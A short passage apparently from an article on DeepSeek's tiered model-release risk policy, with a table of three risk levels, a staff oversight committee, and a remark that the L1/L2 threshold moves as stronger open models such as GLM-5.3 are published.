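| L1 | Those assessed as less risky than the strongest model in a reference group of open ones | Allowed |
| L2 | Those at or above that level but below a reference set of frontier models | Allowed under extra conditions |
| L3 | The highest level | Forbidden unless DeepSeek has recorded a sufficient margin of safety |

DeepSeek also promised not to release any model whose remaining risk it judged unacceptable, and set up a committee of at least seven of its own staff to oversee the policy. The boundary between L1 and L2 depends on the kind of comparison OpenAI made with GPT-2 in 2019, and it moves whenever someone publishes a stronger open model. If DeepSeek counts GLM-5.3 in its reference group, Z.ai's release has already raised the maximum risk a DeepSeek model can pose and still be published without extra conditions.
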